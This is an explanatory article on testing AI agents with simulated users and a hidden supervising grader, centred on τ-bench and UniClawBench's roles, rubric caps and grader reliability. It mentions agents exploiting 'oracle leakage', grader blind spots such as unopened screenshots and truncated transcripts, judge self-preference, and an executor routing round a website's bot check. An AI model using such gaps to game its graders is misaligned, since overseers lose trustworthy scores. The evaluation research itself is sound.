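# Simulated users and hidden supervisors in the multi-turn evaluation of AI agents

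## Why agents are tested with a simulated user

A simulated user is a language model that stands in for a person while researchers test an AI agent. It writes the messages a customer, client or colleague would send, and the agent has to respond to them. Such tests have become common because most agents work for people, who usually send more messages after their first request.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, with some freedom to decide which tool to use and when. It can search the web, run code, edit files or change a database record, and it reads the result of each step before choosing the next. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) counts tool use, replies to the user and internal reasoning as agent actions. After each action, the agent sees only part of the current state, such as a program's error message or the user's next remark.

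The simplest tests have no user beyond the opening request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a single-turn test as a prompt, a response and grading logic. This works well for exam questions, and it can work for agents if the grader checks what the agent did as well as what it reported. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the airline's database now holds a reservation.

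A one-shot test can't show whether an agent can take a correction and then finish the job. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of tasks that experienced professionals from 44 occupations based on their own work. Each model gets one attempt at each task. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and gives the example of a lawyer who revises a brief after hearing from the client.

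People use "multi-turn" both for conversations with a user and for tasks in which a coding agent may edit files and run tests for a hundred steps without hearing from the user again. *SWE-Together* (2026), a coding benchmark built from recorded sessions with real users, distinguishes turns with tools from turns with a user. A test with a fixed request does not show whether the agent would recover from a user's correction, however many tool calls the test allows.

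Adding a simulated user changes the scores a lot. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), agents attempted the same coding tasks under two conditions, with the same final check. The best models solved roughly half the tasks when given the full specification at the start, and 25–27% when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. Some of that drop reflects a harder task, since the agent has to discover the requirements and rework what it has already built. A change in ranking is harder to attribute to difficulty alone. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) compared agents that started each round from a correct reference codebase with agents that had to build on their own earlier code. The top scorer in the first condition came third in the second.

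### People, scripts and models

Simulating a user can cost much less than hiring a person to play one. For *MINT*, an early benchmark with simulated feedback, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that human annotators took 96 seconds per comment, which came to about $90 per 100 comments at average US wages. Evaluating one model on the whole benchmark cost around $100 when GPT-4 wrote the comments, roughly 7% of the cost with human annotators.

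Those are 2023 prices, but the volume of testing has grown since. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UniClawBench*, ran ten models through 400 tasks at an average of about 17 minutes per run, for a total of more than 1,100 hours. Each run included up to two follow-up messages from the user, and much of the work has to be repeated whenever someone tests a new model. *Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation*, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, calls testing with people prohibitively costly.

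A script would be even cheaper than a simulated user, but Chong and colleagues explain that an agent's replies soon diverge from the conversation the script was written for. The script's third message, for example, might answer a question the agent never asked.

The other reason for using a model is repeatability. Human annotators apply inconsistent standards, so agents that work with different people are not tested under quite the same conditions. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) used one fixed model to answer the clarification questions of every search system it compared. *UserSWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, draws a sequence of user personas for each task in advance, so that every agent meets the same changes in the user. The conditions are then comparable but not identical, because the simulated user still reacts to what the agent writes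 and its wording can vary between runs.

Testers who simulate users give up the behaviour of real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the role of the customer in a well-known benchmark. The models were more cooperative than the people and more alike in style. They also tended to give all their information early and rated the agents more favourably. This made the test easier, so agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

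### The two-party loop in τ-bench

The benchmark in that comparison, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), is still a good, simple example of a test with two parties. The agent works in customer service for either an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has tools to read and change the company's database, and it must follow a written policy. GPT-4 plays the customer, based on an instruction that the agent never sees.

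In one instruction, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. The agent has to discover this, tell her how much each option would save, and return the bottle.

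The customer opens the conversation with a request. The agent either replies or calls a tool, and each tool is an ordinary program that always does the same thing to the database. The customer can read the agent's messages but cannot see its tool calls. The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions.

Then a program grades the result:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

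Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can otherwise word its messages and look up information however it likes.

This only works if each task has exactly one correct ending, and most of the work went into ensuring that. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, watched an agent attempt the task, removed any ambiguity they noticed, and repeated the process. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

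Because the customer's wording varies between runs while the underlying request stays fixed, the same task can also serve as a test of reliability. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all of k independent trials succeed. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Three successes in four trials give 0.75 for k = 1 but only 0.5 for k = 2. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models in the original paper, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single trial and fell below 25% at k = 8. The simulated customer added $0.23 per task to the agent's $0.38.

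The program's check is objective and takes little compute, but it can score agents wrongly. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still gets full marks. The check can also fail an agent that does well. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in an airline's policy in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and came up with a better solution for the customer than the expected one, which the benchmark counted as a failure.

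### Holding information and reviewing work

Mei Davis holds information that the agent needs, such as what she wants and what she would settle for, and reveals it in conversation. She never judges a draft. Many later simulated users have had the same role. In *ToolTurns* (2026), the opening request deliberately omits details such as locations, dates and names, and the simulated user supplies them when the agent asks. A good score means that the agent noticed what was missing and used what it was told.

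A simulated user can instead review work and ask for changes. In UniClawBench, the agent starts with its instructions and produces files, screenshots or reports, and the user then points out what is wrong or unfinished. In *AgentHabit* (2026), the simulated user receives finished work, decides whether it is usable for its purpose, and can request changes a limited number of times. A good score in this kind of test means that the agent could repair its own work after the user complained about it.

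OpenAI's remarks on GDPval include examples of a client who reviews work and a client who holds information. In the first, a lawyer revises a brief after the client gives feedback. In the second, a lawyer must talk to the client before deciding whether a brief is the right approach. Real clients do both, and some benchmarks combine these roles. In UserSWE, the user's next request depends on both the result of each round and a fixed pool of information.

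The distinction matters because later evidence on simulated users often concerns only the holding of information. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used τ-bench for their comparison. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users against a private blueprint of what the user knows and doesn't know, with rules such as waiting for the agent to ask and never inventing an unavailable fact. A model could follow all of these rules and still judge a spreadsheet poorly. Findings about tone or cooperativeness may well apply to reviewers too, but researchers would need to show this.

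### Why a third role

τ-bench can tolerate a customer with bad judgment. In one of its conversations the customer wanted a less bright lamp, the agent proposed the wrong one, and the customer approved it without checking its features. The program failed the agent anyway. When the simulated user reviews work, its opinion steers the next attempt, so a lot depends on how much the reviewer knows.

A simulated user that knows the answer will tend to make accurate complaints, but those complaints may reveal the answer. For example, a reviewer who writes that the total should be 4,310 has done the calculation for the agent. Some researchers reveal the criteria on purpose. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a program picks criteria that a research report has failed to meet, and a model turns them into natural-sounding comments. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can revise as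 told without damaging the rest of the report, but a much weaker test of whether it could have found the gaps from an ordinary reader's reaction.

Wang and colleagues measured how feedback changes when the reviewer sees the reference solution. On coding problems, GPT-4's feedback raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 9.6 percentage points without the solution and by 18.4 with it. The figures don't show how much of the extra gain came from better advice and how much from feedback that gave away parts of the solution. On tasks in a simulated household, showing the reviewer the solution turned a gain of 24.6 points into a loss of 9. Wang and colleagues guess that the agent had often taken a different route from the reference, and that comparing the two confused the reviewer.

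Simulated users who only hold information raise a version of this problem. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) notes that the simulator needs enough context to be realistic, but not so much that the task becomes trivial. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) uses the term "oracle leakage" for any departure from an ideal answerer, such as giving away information it would withhold, and warns that agents can learn to exploit it. The danger varies between tests. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of medical tests, found that showing the simulator the diagnosis made a difference of at most 1.4 percentage points, although those simulators supplied clinical findings and did not review anybody's work.

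A reviewer without the answer may accept wrong work, like the customer with the lamp, or ask for changes that don't help. In MINT, feedback from a version of GPT-3.5 lowered GPT-3.5's success rate by 10.4 points, while feedback from GPT-4 raised it by 15.2 points. Neither reviewer had the solutions. A capable reviewer can therefore help a good deal from the visible work alone, though it still cannot know what the grader will check.

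A program like the one in τ-bench can grade an agent only when someone can specify the correct outcome in advance. UniClawBench sends agents to live websites, where a product may cost $199 one day and $179 the next. Its grader therefore has to be a model that can weigh evidence, and Chen and colleagues keep that model separate from the one that talks to the agent.

The evaluation has three roles. The *executor* is the agent under test, and it has access only to the public instruction, its permitted files and tools, and the user's messages. The *hidden supervisor* is a model that grades each attempt against a *rubric*, a private list of weighted checks and score limits. It bases the grade on the *trajectory*, the record of the executor's messages, tool calls, outputs and saved files. The executor is not told that the supervisor exists or shown its reasoning. The *simulated user* reviews the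 visible work, receives a coarse signal of how the grading went, and writes the next message. The roles are separated to prevent *leakage*, the passing of information about the rubric or the reference answer to the executor by any route, including a helpful remark from the user.

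## One run of the three-role loop, step by step

Chen and colleagues published UniClawBench's task template, the prompts for the supervisor and the simulated user, and the record of one complete run, so readers can follow the loop closely. An ordinary program, the runner, starts the executor, copies files to the other two roles, keeps time, and uses the supervisor's output to decide what happens next. The three models never exchange messages directly.

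A task generally consists of two files. The first contains the request to the executor and settings such as the time limits, the input files and the skills to install. A skill is a folder of instructions for using a particular tool, such as GitHub. The second file contains the rubric. The executor gets the request, preceded by a short note on where to find its files and skills, and nothing from the second file.

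The requests read like messages from a demanding client. In one, the executor must turn an excerpt from Alphabet's proxy statement into an organisation chart that the CEO wants for a board presentation. The chart must use solid arrows for reporting lines and dotted ones for committee seats. The executor must also produce a spreadsheet with a source quotation for each relationship, so that the chief of staff can check the work.

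### The loop

1. Start a fresh container, copy in the input files and skills, start any services the task needs, and run its set-up scripts.
2. Send the executor the public task as the user's first message.
3. Let the executor work until it ends its turn or runs out of time.
4. Collect the trajectory and the saved files.
5. Copy them into the supervisor's workspace, next to the rubric and any reference answers. The supervisor returns a verdict, a score and its reasons.
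6. Stop if the verdict is *pass* or *fail*, or if no follow-ups or time remain.
7. Otherwise, give the simulated user the public task, the trajectory, the saved files and a short status signal. The simulated user drafts a message.
8. Put the draft through a rewriting step.
9. Send the result to the executor as the user's next message, and go back to step 3.

Steps 3 to 6 make up one round, which Chen and colleagues call a cycle. With two follow-ups allowed, a run has at most three rounds.

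The container is an isolated software environment with its own files and programs, so nothing an earlier agent did on the machine can help or hinder the next one. It persists between rounds, so the executor still has its saved files after a follow-up. A fresh container doesn't reset anything outside it, though. One task requires the executor to log in to Slack with an Outlook address, and another to summarise 16 days of activity in a GitHub repository. Set-up scripts can load data into a live service before the executor starts. Two runs that share an account might interfere with each other, and the template has a field for marking whether a script is safe to run in parallel.

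During its turn, the executor can use a browser, a command line, desktop applications and local files without interruption. The user speaks at most three times, including the opening request, whereas in τ-bench the customer and the agent may exchange many short messages. If the executor stops to ask a question, it uses up a round, because the runner sends every finished turn to the supervisor. The simulated user could reply, but it has no information about what the client wants beyond the request the executor has already read.

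When the turn ends, the runner gathers the conversation, the record of tool calls, the state of the running programs and the saved files. If the transcript is too long for the supervisor to read in full, the supervisor's default copy contains only the beginning and the end. The complete transcript is also available in slices of up to 80 KB, which the supervisor can open when it suspects that something is missing. Neither the supervisor nor the simulated user receives any screenshots at the start, but both can open the ones they need. These limits save a lot of text and image processing, but they mean that a grade may rest on a partial reading of the run.

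The supervisor works in a separate workspace, and its instructions forbid it to change files or use the network. Its verdict is normally *pass*, *continue* or *fail*, with a fourth value for a breakdown in the test system. *Continue* means the work is wrong or incomplete but the executor could still repair it. *Fail* is for errors beyond repair, and the supervisor is told to favour *continue* whenever another message could help.

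Only *continue* brings in the simulated user. The status signal it receives contains the verdict, a label for the state of the attempt, whether the attempt is recoverable, and the score. The simulated user uses this signal and the visible work to write a short message in the voice of the person who made the original request, in the same language. The rewriting step then removes from the message anything the executor shouldn't learn. Chen and colleagues call this step deterministic, which suggests that it uses fixed rules rather than another model.

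### Who sees what

| | Executor | Hidden supervisor | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trajectory | Yes, its own work | Yes | Yes |
| Saved files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric | No | Yes | No |
| Reference answers | No | Yes | No |
| Supervisor's reasons | No | Writes them | No |
| Verdict and score | No | Writes them | Yes |

The runner enforces the separation between the first and second columns by never copying the hidden files into the executor's container. It also leaves the rubric and reference answers out of the simulated user's workspace, which contains the executor's work.

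The simulated user can still see more than most clients would look at. τ-bench hides the agent's tool calls from its customer, but UniClawBench's simulated user can read them in the transcript. Chen and colleagues want it to behave like a typical user and concentrate on visible progress, the quality of the result and obvious problems, but this depends on the model following its prompt.

### Settings

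UniClawBench has 400 tasks in English and Chinese. Chen and colleagues group them by the main ability each one tests: using skills, exploring unreliable sources, reasoning over long material, understanding images and other media, or coordinating work across applications.

The researchers ran ten models in OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools and manages its work. They also ran three of the models in Nanobot, a lightweight framework, and EDICT, which divides a task among several agents. Each framework had the same basic skills for searching the web, controlling a browser, controlling the desktop and installing software. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 read an average of 1.15 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task and wrote about 11,000, not counting those used by the supervisor and the simulated user.

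In every run, the supervisor and the simulated user were separate agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten executors, so in some runs the same model did the work, graded it and wrote the client's comments. A task file can adjust the supervisor or the simulated user, for example by making the user unusually terse or pointing the supervisor to a checkpoint that is easy to miss.

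Scores run from 0 to 1, and the task template sets the minimum passing score at 0.90. The executor has up to 20 minutes per turn and 30 minutes in total, or 30 and 45 minutes for long-context tasks. These limits exclude time taken by the supervisor and the simulated user.

These limits can matter as much as the number of follow-ups. An executor that spends 20 minutes on its first attempt at a standard task has 10 minutes left to respond to both follow-ups. A slow model may therefore have less time to use the feedback than a fast one, even though each is allowed two follow-ups.

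If a run exceeds either time limit, Chen and colleagues give it the highest score from any turn the executor completed. For example, if an executor scores 0.70 in round one and runs out of time in round two, the task counts as 0.70 in the model's average score. The rule doesn't affect the pass rate, the share of tasks that end with a pass, because a pass in an earlier round would already have ended the run.

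### Checkpoints for a changing web

For many of these tasks, nobody could write down the right answer in advance. One request is to plan a long weekend in Santa Monica for two people flying from San Francisco. The executor has to find nonstop United flights within certain hours on three travel sites, compare three hotels, price rental cars and look for dinner tables at five restaurants, all without booking anything. Fares and table availability can change while the executor works. A rubric can still have fixed checkpoints, such as whether the executor recorded a qualifying flight from each travel site and saved a screenshot of it.

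Stored answers for live sites sometimes go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026), a paper on an agent that operates websites by looking at them, examined failures on 100 public tasks from a live-site benchmark. In 13 of these, the site's data had changed since the reference answer was stored, or the answer defined the quantity differently, so an agent could read the page correctly and still be marked wrong.

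Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, found a higher rate of bad answers in tasks for agents that use online tools, most of which read live data. Their annotators judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. Some of the rest may have been wrong from the start, but a grader that compared agents' answers with the references would still have wrongly penalised agents on about one task in five.

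Kamiński and colleagues instead record how the live tools respond during a successful run, then replay those responses to every agent. They grade whether the agent produced the necessary effects, such as a change to a record or a value that any correct solution must obtain. All agents then meet the same conditions, but an agent that takes an unrecorded route gets an error message and fails, even if the route was sensible. UniClawBench lets the executor try anything on the real site, which makes its results harder to reproduce. Chen and colleagues list the instability of live environments among the benchmark's limitations.

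Scores based on checkpoints can change over time. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the criteria in advance and leaves the answer open. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studios to rent. Any studios are acceptable if the costs add up and stay under the limits, and if each listing page supports the rent and availability date the agent gave. The grader opens those pages during grading. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same saved work, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. New runs a month apart showed no systematic decline. The criteria were still usable, but the scores of the saved work fell because the web no longer supported some of the old recommendations.

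UniClawBench should be less exposed to this, because its supervisor grades after each turn and works from what the executor saved. But a supervisor without network access can't open a hotel's page to check whether the executor misread the price. It needs evidence in the files, which is probably why so many of the requests ask for screenshots, links and logs. If the executor saves a wrong price and no screenshot, the supervisor can mark the evidence as missing but may not be able to tell that the price is wrong.

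Checkpoints don't entirely replace stored answers. UniClawBench's rubric format has a place for reference data, and for live tasks it includes rules for reconciling that data with a page that has since changed. Stored facts are enough for some tasks, such as finding the date and venue of a programming event in Tokyo. The template also allows a second version of a request that uses saved data instead of a live service. Tasks with fixed dates will need something similar. For example, the Santa Monica weekend was 10–13 July 2026, so an executor can no longer search for those flights.

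### The Library of Congress run

Chen and colleagues trace one run from the task file to the final verdict. They chose it to show the loop working, so it illustrates the procedure well but is not evidence of how often a second round succeeds.

The task was to select five records from official Library of Congress sources, each with a clear rights statement and an accessible image. The request ruled out taking the first five search results or treating a thumbnail as proof of a full image. It also listed other traps, including rights statements that cover a collection but not the item, scans of text rather than pictures, and duplicate records of the same image. The executor had to save five files: the selected records, a list of rejected items, notes, the script it used, and a log of the script's run.

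In round one, the executor read the instructions for its browser tool and opened a search page on the Library's website, filtered to public-domain images. A security check for automated visitors blocked it. The executor waited and tried again, then switched to the Library's data interface, which returns machine-readable records. It sent requests to the image server to confirm that the full images existed, removed duplicates, and wrote all five files.

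The supervisor scored this work 0.65 and returned *continue*, largely because the executor seemed to have accepted five records in order from the first page of results. The runner then called the simulated user, which asked the executor to check everything against the Library's official item records and make the saved files consistent.

The executor began round two by rereading its list of rejected items. It concluded that it had written seven entries by hand that its script had never produced, and that it had described one item incorrectly. It then wrote a new script to fetch the official record for every candidate, though it could have just corrected the text.

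In those records, the executor found two problems that the user's message had not mentioned. One candidate, which the executor called the Koussevitzky item, had no rights statement in the relevant field. Another was a digitised card catalogue, not an audio recording. The executor rewrote the program that selected the images and reran it, producing a new selection of five records and a list of seven rejected items, with evidence from the official records. It then opened the selection, the list and the notes to check them.

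The supervisor scored the second attempt at 0.96 and returned *pass*. The runner closed the run after two rounds, with one follow-up unused.

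## How the hidden supervisor grades an attempt

Every UniClawBench task has a private rubric file, and the supervisor grades the attempt against it. The file has nine parts, but the score comes from only two: a list of weighted checkpoints and a list of score caps.

The weights of the checkpoints add up to 1. Depending on the checkpoint, the supervisor gives a yes or no, a mark on a scale, or a mark based on a count. A cap is the highest score an attempt can get if it has a particular fault. If checkpoint $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gets a mark $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the caps that apply, then

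$$\text{score} = \min\Big(\sum_i w_i s_i,\; c_1,\; c_2,\; \dots\Big)$$

A cap can lower the weighted sum but never raise it.

The rest of the file helps the supervisor interpret what it finds. It separates files the executor must produce from preferences about their format, lists alternative names and numeric tolerances, and divides scores into bands for *pass*, *continue* and *fail*. If the score falls in the *continue* band, the supervisor can ask for one focused follow-up.

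Some benchmarks don't use weights or caps. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents respect requirements that the user never states, such as checking that a backup exists before deleting files. Each scenario typically has three to five yes-or-no criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. The grader has no weights to interpret, but the agent fails for a small omission just as it does for losing the user's only copy of a document. UniClawBench can score these two failures differently because it uses weights and caps.

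### The Library of Congress rubric

The rubric for the Library of Congress run has five checkpoints. The marks below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Checkpoint | Weight | Example mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selected records meet the request | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| The executor explored enough candidates and explained its rejections | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| The required files exist and contain checkable evidence | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
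| The executor avoided the traps and obeyed the constraints | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| The script, report and logs are clear | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| **Weighted sum** | **1.00** | | **0.90** |

Suppose this executor lost marks on the traps because it treated thumbnails as proof of full images. Its weighted sum is 0.90, just enough to pass. But that fault caps the final score at 0.55, so the attempt doesn't pass. Without the cap, the executor would lose only 0.06 for a mistake that could make its records useless to the client.

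The rubric has nine caps, three written for this task and six general ones:

| Highest possible score | Fault |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | The executor ignored the task's main restriction on sources |
| 0.40 | The results are simply the first five search hits |
| 0.40 | Most of the required files are missing |
| 0.55 | The executor treated thumbnails as full images |
| 0.55 | There is no evidence of exploration, so the executor could have guessed the result |
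| 0.65 | Key source evidence has no link to the final records |
| 0.70 | Rights statements are unclear or don't come from official Library pages |
| 0.75 | The answer is mostly correct but lacks negative evidence for the major traps |
| 0.85 | Only minor files, logs or details are missing |

All of these are below the passing score of 0.90, so any one of them rules out a pass. Even a missing log can prevent a pass, although clarity has only a tenth of the weight.

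These caps may explain part of the gap between the models' average scores and their pass rates. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.774 but passed only 40.7% of the tasks, and the other models showed similar gaps. Chen and colleagues call this "halfway failure" and attribute it to irrecoverable errors in long runs. If other tasks have similar caps, some of the gap comes from the scoring, because an attempt with one minor omission can score 0.85 and still count as a failure.

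### Where the 0.65 came from

The supervisor gave round one a score of 0.65 and reported high confidence in it. It accepted that the executor had done real research and saved all the required files, but wrote that taking records in order from a single page of 25 results appeared to violate the instruction not to take the first five. An answer that is "simply the first five search hits" can score at most 0.40.

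The cap arguably didn't apply. The executor's script checked each record before accepting it, so the five picks may not have been the first five hits, and their position on the page wasn't the only reason for choosing them. But the supervisor didn't make this argument. It described the fault in nearly the same words as the cap and then gave a score well above the limit the cap set.

The cap for evidence with no link to the final records is exactly 0.65. The supervisor did object that the executor had written its exclusion notes afterwards, and that they had nothing to do with how it chose the five. An ordinary weighted sum could also come to 0.65, for example with marks of 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.85 on the five checkpoints. The supervisor's output has fields for the overall score and a written explanation, but none for individual checkpoints or caps, so a reader can't tell which calculation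 it used, or whether it did one at all.

A score of 0.40 might well have led to *continue* too, since the executor could still repair the work. (Chen and colleagues published the weights and caps for this task but not its score bands.) The difference would have mattered more if the executor had run out of time in round two, because the task would then have counted as 0.65 in the average instead of 0.40.

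To prevent loose scoring, the supervisor's prompt requires it to use only the listed checkpoints and caps, apply numeric tolerances literally, and not deduct points because the work "could be more thorough". The supervisor can mention a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, but can't subtract points for it. However, the first line of the Library of Congress checkpoints describes them as guidance and lets the supervisor adjust the weights, leaving only the caps firm.

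Changing the weights can have much the same effect as inventing a criterion. An attempt that earns full marks on everything except exploring candidates, where it earns half, scores 0.90 with the published weights and passes. If the supervisor moves 0.10 of the weight from evidence to exploration, the same attempt scores 0.85 and goes back to the executor.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined this problem in rubrics that list criteria but give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Models without a reasoning step made up a majority rule and chose the response that met more criteria. A stronger reasoning model still didn't state the premises behind its trade-offs. Under these conditions, a grader can agree with people, but nobody can check how it weighed the criteria. UniClawBench's rubric is more specific because it includes numbers, but the supervisor may adjust them, which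 brings back some of the problem.

Graders also misapply clear criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes a case in which GPT-5.4, the model behind UniClawBench's supervisor, checked whether a coding agent had merged similar tests into parameterised ones. It identified some merged tests but missed the repetitive ones that remained, and marked the criterion as met. On another task, Claude Opus 4.7 was too strict. An answer correctly described some GitHub search filters, but the grader marked it down for not explicitly calling them a necessary safeguard, which the rubric did not require.

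The closest parallel to the 0.65 comes from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), in which models graded students' math solutions and tended to be lenient when the argument looked plausible or the final answer was right. In two of the cases it discusses, the grader named the student's key error but still gave more marks than the rubric allowed, so better error detection wouldn't fix the problem.

### What a grading error does to the run

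In a test with one attempt, a grading error changes one score. In UniClawBench it also decides whether the executor keeps working.

If the supervisor passes inadequate work, the run ends and the task counts as a success. The executor gets no feedback on the mistake, and no later round can reveal it. One instruction in the prompt may make such mistakes more likely. When a rubric asks for a screenshot, the instruction lets the supervisor accept the file's existence, name and supporting text without opening it, unless the checkpoint depends on what the picture shows. A screenshot of the wrong page could therefore pass.

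If the supervisor returns *continue* for correct work, the simulated user is told that the attempt fell short and has to come up with a plausible reason. It then complains to the executor about a finished job, which wastes time, and may ask for a change that makes the work worse. A false *continue* is sometimes harmless, though, because the supervisor may pass the work in the next round.

A false pass can't be corrected in this way, and each extra round adds another opportunity for one. Suppose the work never becomes good enough and the supervisor has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it each time. Over three rounds, the chance of a false pass is

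$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

This assumes the errors are independent. But the supervisor would often judge the same flaw the same way each time, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

A false *fail* also ends the run, which presumably explains the instruction to favour *continue*.

In later rounds, the supervisor must not deduct points for something it didn't flag before, unless the executor's new work has created a new violation of the rubric. Chen and colleagues call finding fresh complaints "gold-plating" and treat it as a scoring bug. Without this rule, an executor could fix everything the supervisor objected to and then fail for something that had been there all along.

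The drawback is that the supervisor's oversights become permanent. In round one of the Library of Congress run, for example, the supervisor didn't mention that the Koussevitzky item lacked a rights statement. If that item had been among the five selected records and the executor had left it there, the rule would have prevented the supervisor from deducting for it in round two, even though unclear rights cap the score at 0.70. A fairer rule might let the supervisor correct its own mistake and give the executor an extra round to respond.

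### The reliability study

Chen and colleagues compared the supervisor's grades with those of human experts on a random sample of 50 completed trajectories. Three experts independently gave each trajectory a pass or fail and a score for how complete the work was. The researchers took the majority vote on passing and averaged the three scores.

The supervisor agreed with the majority on 46 of the 50 trajectories (92%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 81% to 97% by Wilson's method.

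Raw agreement also depends on how often agents pass. The ten models in the main experiment passed about 31% of their tasks on average. If the sample had a similar pass rate, a grader that marked every attempt as a failure would agree with the experts roughly 69% of the time. The supervisor agreed with them much more often, and under the same assumption its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.8.

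Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the four disagreements were false passes and how many were false failures. At a pass rate of 31%, the supervisor would have passed about 16 of the 50 trajectories, so anywhere from none to about a quarter of those passes could be wrong.

The supervisor's scores matched the experts' less closely than its pass-or-fail decisions did. The Pearson correlation between its scores and the experts' average was 0.71, which means that a straight-line relationship accounts for about half of the variation. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, was 0.68. This is enough to separate strong work from weak work, but small differences between two models' average scores call for some caution.

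A correlation also doesn't measure whether the supervisor scores too high or too low on average. If the supervisor added 0.05 to every score, the correlation would stay the same, but some attempts would cross the 0.90 line. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the average offset between model and human scores for this reason.

The study tested the supervisor, not the simulated user. The experts judged the executor's work. The researchers didn't ask them whether the simulated user sounded like a client, gave away part of the rubric or asked for sensible changes in its follow-up messages. The figures also don't cover the choice between *continue* and *fail*, because the experts gave only a pass or a fail. A supervisor could be right about the finished work in 92% of cases and still send executors back for poor reasons along the way.

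### When the supervisor grades its own model

GPT-5.4 was both the supervisor and one of the ten executors. It had the highest average score, 0.774, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.763, but it came third by pass rate, behind Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. A small bias in its own favour could explain its lead in the average score.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of bias with twelve models, each of which graded its own work and everyone else's. They first used tasks that a program could check, so they knew which criteria each answer had really met. For a judge $J$ and a model $G$, let $O(J,G)$ be the share of criteria failed by $G$ that $J$ wrongly marks as met. Self-preference is then the ratio

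$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over models } G \text{ from other families}}$$

A lenient judge can have a ratio of 1 if it is equally lenient with all the work it grades. On coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its mistakes were rare but heavily concentrated in its verdicts on its own work.

Difficulty could explain part of that, because a strong model tends to fail only on hard tests, where any judge would struggle. When Pombal and colleagues compared cases of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest one. On a test of simple instructions, its ratio was 1.47, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no bias. On medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than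 expected from its general leniency.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives a reason to expect smaller self-preference effects. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unsure how to grade answers to it, and some of its guesses will favour its own response by accident. In reproductions of four earlier papers, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Those reproductions predate the work of Pombal and colleagues, whose control for difficulty partly addresses the same problem.

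More reasoning may not do much to reduce a judge's self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, but Pombal and colleagues found no such improvement on their test of simple instructions. UniClawBench's supervisor ran at high reasoning effort, which doesn't rule out self-preference.

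The size of the bias in UniClawBench is unknown. The rubric and reference answers should limit it, though Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with entirely objective criteria. Another risk is that GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake in both roles, for example by misreading a chart as the executor and again as the supervisor. The reliability study can't resolve this, because a random sample of 50 trajectories from ten models would contain only about five by GPT-5.4. Regrading GPT-5.4's runs with a supervisor from another company would be a more direct test.

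Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's evaluation has the same problem as UniClawBench. They used one version of GPT-5.2 to grade 16 models, and another version ranked first.

### Keeping the roles in different families

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents EYT-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well a model keeps up a personal conversation over many turns. The simulated user, the model under test and the judge must all come from different model families.

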